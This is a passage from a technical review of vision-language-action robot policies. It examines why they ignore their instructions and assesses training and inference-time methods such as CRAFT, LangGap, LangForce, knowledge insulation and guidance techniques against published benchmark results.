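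Generated movements can be wrong, so CRAFT, a method from Yang and colleagues, reuses real ones. Suppose the demonstrations include putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. CRAFT takes a view in which the robot is holding the yellow cube and changes the instruction to name the green plate. No recording shows the right movement from that view, but one shows the robot placing the green cube on the green plate. The network computes one internal code for the required skill, from the images and the instruction, and another for the current situation, from the images alone. CRAFT combines the skill code from the yellow-cube view and changed instruction with the situation code from the green-plate recording, and trains the network to predict the movement in that recording. To predict it correctly, the network has to encode "place on the green plate" in the skill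 code.

CRAFT training raised success on mismatched cubes and plates from below 10% to at least 64% in simulation. An agent needs the instruction to pass this test, because the old habit of matching colours always gives the wrong answer. But CRAFT assumes that every task has the same fixed sequence of operations, such as picking and then placing.

These methods target the scene shortcut, but a policy with an instruction shortcut can still satisfy them without locating the named object. Chen and colleagues therefore reverse CAST's approach by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the scene so that the same words require a different movement. Preventing both shortcuts would require training on different instructions in the same scene and on the same instruction in different scenes.

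### LangGap: one added task and many

If a lack of competing tasks is the problem, demonstrating more tasks in the same scene should solve it. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested this on LIBERO. They kept the layouts of existing scenes and wrote 59 new instructions, after checking in the simulator that each task was possible. The instructions change the meaning in four ways. The list gives the success rates of π0.5 before any extra training:

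- **Object** (38 tasks): pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl. Success was 29.3%.
- **Destination** (13 tasks): put the object on the stove instead of the plate. Success was 0%.
- **Spatial description** (5 tasks): take the bowl beside the plate instead of the identical bowl beside the ramekin. Success was 11.0%.
- **Action** (3 tasks): open a drawer instead of moving a bowl. Success was 31.7%.

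On the 40 official tasks, the same policy succeeded 93.8% of the time. π0.5 scored 97% on the Goal suite, where the same scene can call for putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so it can evidently use a destination in a familiar sentence. It did not do so in its 260 failures with new destinations. Hou and Zhao conclude from those failures that it almost completely ignores descriptions of where to put things, which is too strong given its Goal score.

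The researchers then used scripted arm movements to record about 150 demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks, and fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures. The last column shows the number of training steps divided by the number of tasks.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Success before | Success after | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% | 20,000 |
| 1 official, 5 new | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% | 33,000 |
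| 40 official, 5 new | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% | 4,400 |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% | 12,500 |
| 40 official, 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% | 3,600 |

Success rose to 90%, or nine of ten episodes, from what the abstract describes as 0%. This does not show that the policy depends more on the instruction, because a policy that practises only one task can do that task whatever the instruction. Hou and Zhao also attribute the rise to memorisation. To test whether the retrained policy followed instructions, they would have had to ask it to do the scene's original task.

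The 28% success rate (14 of 50 episodes) is more informative but still ambiguous. If all six training tasks shared a layout, a skilled policy that ignored its instruction and chose among them at random would succeed about 17% of the time, or in about eight episodes. The policy did best on spatial descriptions, at 60%, and succeeded in only 10–20% of episodes when the object changed.

On all 59 new tasks, the policies trained on 45 and 56 tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before training. Their success on the official tasks fell to 89.5% and 85.5%. Hou and Zhao interpret the results as a fundamental limit on what current VLAs can learn about varied language. However, the policies did badly even on tasks they had practised, so the experiment mostly measured a failure to learn those tasks, which could have other causes. Each new task got far less practice because the training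 mixture included 40 official tasks, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card. Several VLAs learn all ten Goal tasks almost perfectly, so sharing a scene does not in itself make tasks unlearnable. LangGap shows that training an existing policy on a few thousand added demonstrations can fail, but not that more varied data would fail in general.

### Deriving the LangForce objective

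Collecting new demonstrations is expensive, so Lian and colleagues tried to get more out of existing ones by changing the loss. Their method, LangForce, starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into three parts:

π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = p(ℓ | *a*, *v*) · p(*a* | *v*) / p(ℓ | *v*).

Here p(*a* | *v*) is the vision-only policy, which gives the probability of a movement for somebody who sees the scene but not the instruction. The term p(ℓ | *a*, *v*) is the probability that an observer who sees both the scene and the movement would assign to the instruction, and p(ℓ | *v*) is the same for an observer who sees only the scene. Dividing both sides by p(*a* | *v*) and taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood ratio:

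log [π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) / p(*a* | *v*)] = log p(ℓ | *a*, *v*) − log p(ℓ | *v*).

The left side measures how much the instruction changed the probability of the movement, and the right side measures how much the movement reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene already shows. The two sides are always equal, and their average is the mutual information I(ℓ; *a* | *v*).

Suppose a kitchen has two equally common tasks, opening the drawer and lifting the kettle. The policy reaches for the drawer with probability 0.9 when told to open the drawer and 0.1 when told to lift the kettle. Somebody who doesn't know the instruction would expect a reach for the drawer half the time, so the ratio for a correct reach is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Seeing the reach raises an observer's confidence that the instruction was to open the drawer by the same ratio, from 0.5 to 0.9. A policy that ignored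 the instruction would reach for the drawer with probability 0.5 either way, so its ratio would be 1, or zero bits.

When the scene already determines the instruction, p(ℓ | *v*) is 1 and the ratio cannot exceed 1, so the objective cannot add information missing from the data. Lian and colleagues therefore describe collecting data in ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and their loss as a way to make better use of existing data.

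### Two branches from one network

To estimate both policies with one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model. Only the network's internal values for these tokens go on to the module that produces movements. In this type of model, each token can take in information only from tokens before it, so the order determines what the queries can read:

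- With the order images, queries, instruction, the queries see only the images. This branch learns the vision-only policy.
- With the order images, instruction, queries, they see both. This branch learns the full policy, and it is the only one that runs on the robot.

Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated movement. A stop-gradient prevents the vision-only branch's movement loss from changing the vision-language model. That loss trains only the movement module, so the rest of the network cannot learn a scene shortcut from it.

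The ratio term uses the network's ability to predict text:

L_ratio = log p(ℓ | *v*, *Q*) − sg[log p(ℓ | *v*)].

*Q* stands for the queries in the vision-only branch, and sg marks another stop-gradient. Without it, the network could increase the difference by becoming worse at predicting instructions from images. The total loss is

L = 0.7 · L_full + 0.3 · L_vision − 0.1 · L_ratio,

where L_full and L_vision are the errors in the two branches' predicted movements.

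The implemented ratio differs from the derived one. The derived ratio measures how well the demonstrated movement reveals the instruction, but the implemented one uses queries from the vision-only branch in place of the movement. The network computes these queries from the images alone, so they cannot contain anything about the instruction that the images do not. For a perfect predictor, the two terms would therefore be equal and the ratio would always be zero. Lian and colleagues treat the queries as a stand-in for an action, but they represent the action the vision-only branch would choose, which is the same whatever the instruction.

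The second stop-gradient adds to the problem. Because it blocks the gradient through one term, maximising this difference changes the network exactly as maximising log p(ℓ | *v*, *Q*) alone would. In effect, the loss trains the network to predict the instruction from the scene through the queries. Lian and colleagues themselves warn that learning to predict instructions from scenes can strengthen the shortcut. LangForce may still work, but the derivation does not explain why.

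### What LangForce improved

The average success rates on the four SimplerEnv tasks were:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.2% |
| Also trained to predict the instruction from the images | 56.9% |
| With action queries | 57.5% |
| With queries and both branches, but no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

About half of the 11.3-point gain came before the ratio term was added. The original policy's score is also less certain than the others. It comes from earlier work, and its results on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, which is consistent with 24 episodes per task and a sampling error of four or five points. The gain is larger than that error, but whether success on this benchmark requires instructions is disputed.

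On LIBERO's Goal suite, which requires the instruction, success rose from 97.4% to 99.4%. On the Long suite, where a vision-only policy can score 86%, it rose more, from 92.0% to 95.2%. At least some of the improvement therefore probably has little to do with the instructions.

The tests on a real arm come closer to measuring instruction dependence. Lian and colleagues trained the robot to pick up an eggplant, a pepper, a carrot or a cucumber, with 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the original policy in 71. If all four vegetables were on the table, a robot that ignored its instruction would succeed at most about 30 times, so both policies were using the instruction. The researchers did not separate wrong choices from failed grasps, so LangForce's 26 extra successes could have come from fewer of either.

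In another task, the robot had to put coloured blocks in a box. With a single block of a familiar colour, LangForce succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the original policy in 21. With a block in red, a colour missing from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in nine trials and the original policy in two. π0.5 did about as well as LangForce, with 25 successes for the familiar colour and seven for red. The result for red suggests that LangForce connected a new colour word to an object more often than the original policy did, but it still failed in 21 of the 30 red-block trials.

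Unlike the original policy, LangForce could still answer ordinary text questions after robot training. But a model can stay fluent without following instructions. The version that learned to predict instructions from images still produced fluent text, but it answered a general question about language models with a command to pick up some broccoli.

### Protecting the vision-language model

A pretrained vision-language model connects the word "spoon" with pictures of spoons, and robot training can damage that connection. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace part of the damage to the action expert, the smaller network that policies like π0 use to produce smooth movements quickly. Because the action expert starts with random weights, its early errors are a poor guide to how the vision-language model should change, but they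 still pass back into that model and alter it. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues also blame the action expert's random starting weights, which they say bias training towards a vision-only policy.

Freezing the vision-language model would protect it completely, but Driess and colleagues found that frozen models did not know enough about robots, and scored 0% at folding shirts. They made three changes instead:

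- **Two forms of action.** The vision-language model learns to predict movements as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as it predicts words, while the action expert learns to produce the same movements as continuous values. Only the action expert runs on the robot.
- **A stop-gradient.** The action expert can read the vision-language model's internal values, but its errors cannot change that model.
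- **Co-training.** The vision-language model continues to practise describing images, answering questions about them and locating objects while it learns to control robots.

The stop-gradient works only in combination with the discrete actions, because otherwise the vision-language model would learn nothing about movement.

Unlike most of the studies above, this one scored instruction following separately from task completion. In one test, a robot arm had to clear 12 objects from a table, following commands about which to take. π0 often picked up the wrong object, such as a piece of trash when told to put away a spoon. The insulated policy followed commands well and completed the most work. A version of OpenVLA-OFT also followed them well but completed the least.

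When the robot had to put objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, the policy followed instructions less well without the stop-gradient. On the table task, co-training was enough for the policy to follow instructions well even without the stop-gradient. Co-training mattered most when the instruction named an object that was not in the robot data. These comparisons are evidence that instruction dependence itself rose, although each used only ten episodes per task. There was no such benefit on LIBERO, where the insulated policy scored at most 95.6% on the Goal suite, compared with 95.8% for π0.

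Neither protection removes the redundancy in the demonstrations. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still sometimes ignores its instruction, probably because of correlations in the training data. In most LIBERO-CF episodes, π0.5, which uses an earlier form of the same approach, still did the task it had learned for the scene.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* measured attention in the π policies and found that only π0.5 still linked an object's name to the moved object. This suggests that the protection preserves that link. π0-FAST had lost the link even though it has no action expert to disrupt it. It trained only on robot data, whereas π0.5 also trained on material from the web, so co-training may matter more here than blocking gradients. However, preserving the link does not make the arm use it.

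## 2026: Strengthening the instruction when the agent acts

Lian and colleagues' LangForce method changes a policy's weights through training. In 2026, several teams instead tried to correct an already trained policy while it controls the robot. This can work only if the policy already responds to its instruction, but too weakly to override its learned habits.

### Extrapolating away from the habit

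Fang and colleagues adapted a technique that makes image generators follow their captions more closely. In their version, counterfactual action guidance, the policy predicts a movement a_c from the images and the instruction, and also a movement a_u from the images alone. The robot then carries out

a = a_u + ω(a_c − a_u).

The difference a_c − a_u estimates how far the instruction shifts the movement. Setting ω to 1 gives the original policy, and a larger ω moves the arm further in the direction of the shift.

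Suppose the old target is to the left of the gripper and the requested object is to the right. From the images alone, the policy would move 4 cm left (−4). With the instruction, it would move only 1 cm left (−1), so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, but the arm still goes left. With ω = 1.5, the movement becomes −4 + 1.5 × 3 = +0.5, and the arm starts towards the requested object. If the instruction asks for the scene's usual task, both predictions should be about −4 and guidance should change little. A policy that ignores its instruction completely also makes two equal predictions, so guidance can't help it.

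Guidance can also overshoot. If the policy already moves the correct 2 cm to the right, the same ω gives −4 + 1.5 × 6 = +5, which is 3 cm too far. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω makes the robot handle objects less accurately. They set ω to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

They obtained a_u in two ways. One version runs the same policy with a blank instruction, which needs no extra training but gives the policy unfamiliar input. The other uses a separate vision-only policy trained on the same demonstrations. The table shows average results, in per cent, on LIBERO-CF, their test of new instructions in familiar scenes.

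| Policy | Source of a_u | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | Blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | Trained vision-only policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| π0 | No guidance | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | Blank instruction | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | Trained vision-only policy | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
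| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank instruction | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Trained vision-only policy | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

The trained version did better for all three policies. But guidance more often stopped the robots from doing the old task than got them to do the new one. With the trained version, OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell by 38 points on the old task and rose by only 2 points on the new one.

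Some of the drop in old tasks probably came from clumsier handling. With the blank version, π0 touched the old target almost as often as before (59.3% of episodes, down from 63.0%) but completed the old task much less often. A later test of π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* supports this explanation. The blank version lowered success on LIBERO's original tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, and on the Long suite from 92.4% to 73.0%. Guidance should make little difference on these tasks, so the unfamiliar blank input is a likely cause of the drop.

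### Results on a real arm

Fang and colleagues tested the trained version with π0.5 in six of their real scenes. On the alternative tasks, which the robot had practised at most once, successes rose from 46 to 73 of 120 trials, and the robot went for the right object or place in 96 trials instead of 81. On the main task of each scene, successes rose from 48 to 52 of 60. The trained version did no visible harm to these familiar tasks, unlike the blank version in simulation.

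With guidance, the robot succeeded 27 more times but made only 15 more correct choices, so better handling or chance must account for some of the extra successes. For example, when told to put a cup in a basket without guidance, the robot went for the basket in ten trials and succeeded in two. With guidance, it went for the basket in nine trials and succeeded in six.

Guidance had little effect in the task with three identical cups, which showed the clearest scene shortcut in these tests. Correct choices of the left or right cup rose only from 5 to 7 in 20 trials. Guidance helped more in the task with the apple and the banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot stopped after the apple in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 without guidance.

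More demonstrations helped about as much as guidance. On four alternative tasks with one demonstration each, π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 40 trials. Guidance raised this to 20, a second demonstration of each task raised it to 22, and the two together raised it to 30. With no demonstrations of these tasks, the guided robot succeeded only at putting the cup on the plate.

Predicting each sequence of 15 actions took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the blank version and 133 with the trained one. The trained version also needed 16.5 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8.5. Training its vision-only policy on LIBERO took about three hours on eight H100 processors.

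### Steering the scores of actions

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, propose a similar method called residual semantic steering. They apply the extrapolation to the scores a policy gives to possible actions, before it settles on one:

s̃ = s(*a* | *o*, ∅) + γ[s(*a* | *o*, ℓ) − s(*a* | *o*, ∅)].

Here ∅ stands for a missing instruction, and γ plays the same role as ω. The full method also trains the policy on paraphrases written by a language model, so only the steering part can be used without changing the weights.

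On LIBERO, the researchers averaged the success rate over the original instructions and eight altered versions. Steering raised the average from 52.4% to 64.5% for π0 and from 75.9% to 84.4% for π0.5. Adding the training on paraphrases raised it further, to 82.2% for π0 and 87.0% for π0.5.

These gains are poor evidence that the policies depend more on their instructions. One of the largest occurred when the instructions were blank, where π0's success rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. A robot that succeeds without an instruction is doing the scene's usual task. The formula should also make no difference here, because a blank instruction and a missing one should give the same scores. The improvement may therefore come from the fine-tuning that Zhan and colleagues gave their policies.

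Rewording the Goal suite's instructions is a better test because a policy needs those instructions to succeed. On five kinds of rewording, steering raised π0's average success only from 45.1% to 49.3%, while training on paraphrases alone raised it to 66.8%. For π0.5, steering added less than one percentage point. On new combinations of familiar objects, π0.5 averaged 49.7% without steering and 48.0% with it.

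### Redistributing attention

Zhang and colleagues intervene inside the network. They start from the observation that some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever their relevance. Their method, instruction-guided attention recalibration, has three steps:

1. It identifies sinks by looking for tokens with extreme values in a few dimensions of the network's internal state.
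2. It selects the parts of the attention mechanism that look at the images without concentrating on sinks there.
3. In those parts, it reduces the attention to sinks in the text by 40% and divides the freed attention among the other text tokens, in proportion to what they already receive.

Suppose an action token gives 70% of its attention to the images, 20% to a start marker that acts as a sink, and 10% to the words of the instruction. After the change, the marker gets 12%, the words get 18%, and the images still get 70%. This formula only moves attention from one part of the text to another, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as correcting an imbalance between vision and language.

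On ICBench, which gives instructions that contradict the scene, the method had its largest effects in the Goal suite. OpenVLA-OFT's rate of completing the original task fell from 90–98% of episodes, depending on the type of contradiction, to 58–70%. π0's rate fell from 76–90% to 36–46%, but with a different version of the method that contrasts predictions. π0.5's rate changed little and was still 83–96%. In the Spatial and Object suites, all three policies still completed the original task in at least 76% of episodes.

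With normal instructions, average success changed by at most 1.5 points, so the method did not make the policies generally erratic. However, ICBench still can't show whether they became better at following instructions.

### When the words recall the wrong place

Guidance amplifies the difference between a policy's actions with and without an instruction, including every effect of the words. In a policy with an instruction shortcut, it therefore also strengthens the pull towards the named object's old place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found this when it applied the blank version of counterfactual action guidance to π0.5 after moving the target. Reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50 episodes, and in most episodes the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Reaches for the orange juice rose from 14 to 47, so guidance can help with one object and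 harm with another.

The paper's own method, pathway-separated guidance, adjusts the image route and the direct route separately, because the first had helped π0.5 reach moved objects and the second had pulled the arm away from them. π0.5 produces its movements by turning random noise into a sequence of actions in ten small steps, and the velocity *v* is the change it predicts at each step. The method computes *v* normally and with each route cut:

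- v_g is the amount by which *v* changes when the main camera's image tokens can read the names of objects.
- v_d is the amount by which *v* changes when the action tokens can read the instruction directly.

It then replaces *v* with

ṽ = *v* + *a*·v_g − *b*·v_d.

The researchers set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1, which strengthens the influence of the object's current location and removes the direct influence of the instruction.

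Suppose the soup is now on the right and its old place is on the left. The image route contributes +0.5 and the direct route −3, and without an instruction the arm would have no bias to either side. If the effects add up, *v* is −2.5. Guidance with the whole instruction and ω = 1.5 gives −3.75, which moves the arm further left, away from the soup. Separating the routes gives −2.5 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 = +3, so the arm goes right.

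The table compares the methods' results, in per cent, in the paper's tests of π0.5. The moved targets come from the Object suite, and the new instructions from three of LIBERO-CF's four suites. A reach means the gripper first closes on the requested object.

| Method | Moved targets: reached | Moved targets: success | New instructions: reached | New instructions: success | Original tasks: success |
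|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 96.7 |
| Counterfactual action guidance, blank | 26.6 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 17.9 | 87.7 |
| Counterfactual action guidance, trained | – | – | 30.7 | 19.0 | – |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 52.6 | 40.8 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 95.2 |
| Residual semantic steering, with its training | 78.8 | 54.8 | – | – | 96.6 |

Separating the routes more than doubled success on moved targets, with little loss on the original tasks. On new instructions, it did about as well as the trained version of counterfactual action guidance, without a second policy. It also beat the blank version on those instructions, mostly by reaching the right object more often, though their success rates were almost equal. Each prediction took about 0.25 seconds, against 0.24 for the blank version and 0.16 without guidance.

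The gain on moved targets is probably somewhat smaller than in the table, because the researchers chose *a* and *b* using some of the test episodes. On episodes that shared no task or starting state with the ones used for that choice, the share that reached the moved target rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, and the success rate rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. In a separate comparison, each correction helped on its own, and both together helped more. π0.5 reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes without guidance, 75 with only the direct effect removed, 89 with only the image effect strengthened, and 105 with both.

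Residual semantic steering did even better on moved targets, but Zhan and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy themselves for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from steering.

### Objects that guidance does not reach

Even with pathway-separated guidance, π0.5 fails to complete the task with about three in five moved targets, although it succeeds 98% of the time when the same objects are in their usual places. Results also varied widely by object. The guided policy reached six of the ten objects in 48% to 100% of episodes, but it reached the tomato sauce only once in 50 episodes and never reached the salad dressing, BBQ sauce or ketchup.

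For the BBQ sauce, the cause seems to be that π0.5 doesn't connect the name with the object. Attention from the name doesn't favor the sauce over other objects, so strengthening the image route amplifies nothing useful. π0 has the same limit, since its attention doesn't follow moved objects. With pathway-separated guidance, π0 reached 6 of 500 moved targets and completed none of the tasks.

Guidance also works less well when targets are moved farther. In another test, with ten objects, the guided π0.5 reached 67 of 143 targets that the researchers had moved by 20 to 30 cm, but only 17 of 246 that they had moved more than 30 cm. Without guidance, it reached 16 of the first group and none of the second.

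Reaching an object also does not ensure that the robot can finish the task. The guided policy closed its gripper on the moved orange juice in every episode but got it into the basket in only 14%. In scenes from the Goal suite with targets more than 30 cm from their usual places, the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position. Reaches rose from 50% to 81%, but success rose only from 13% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures therefore came after the robot reached the right object. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their own method, which cannot supply a skill that the policy has never learned.
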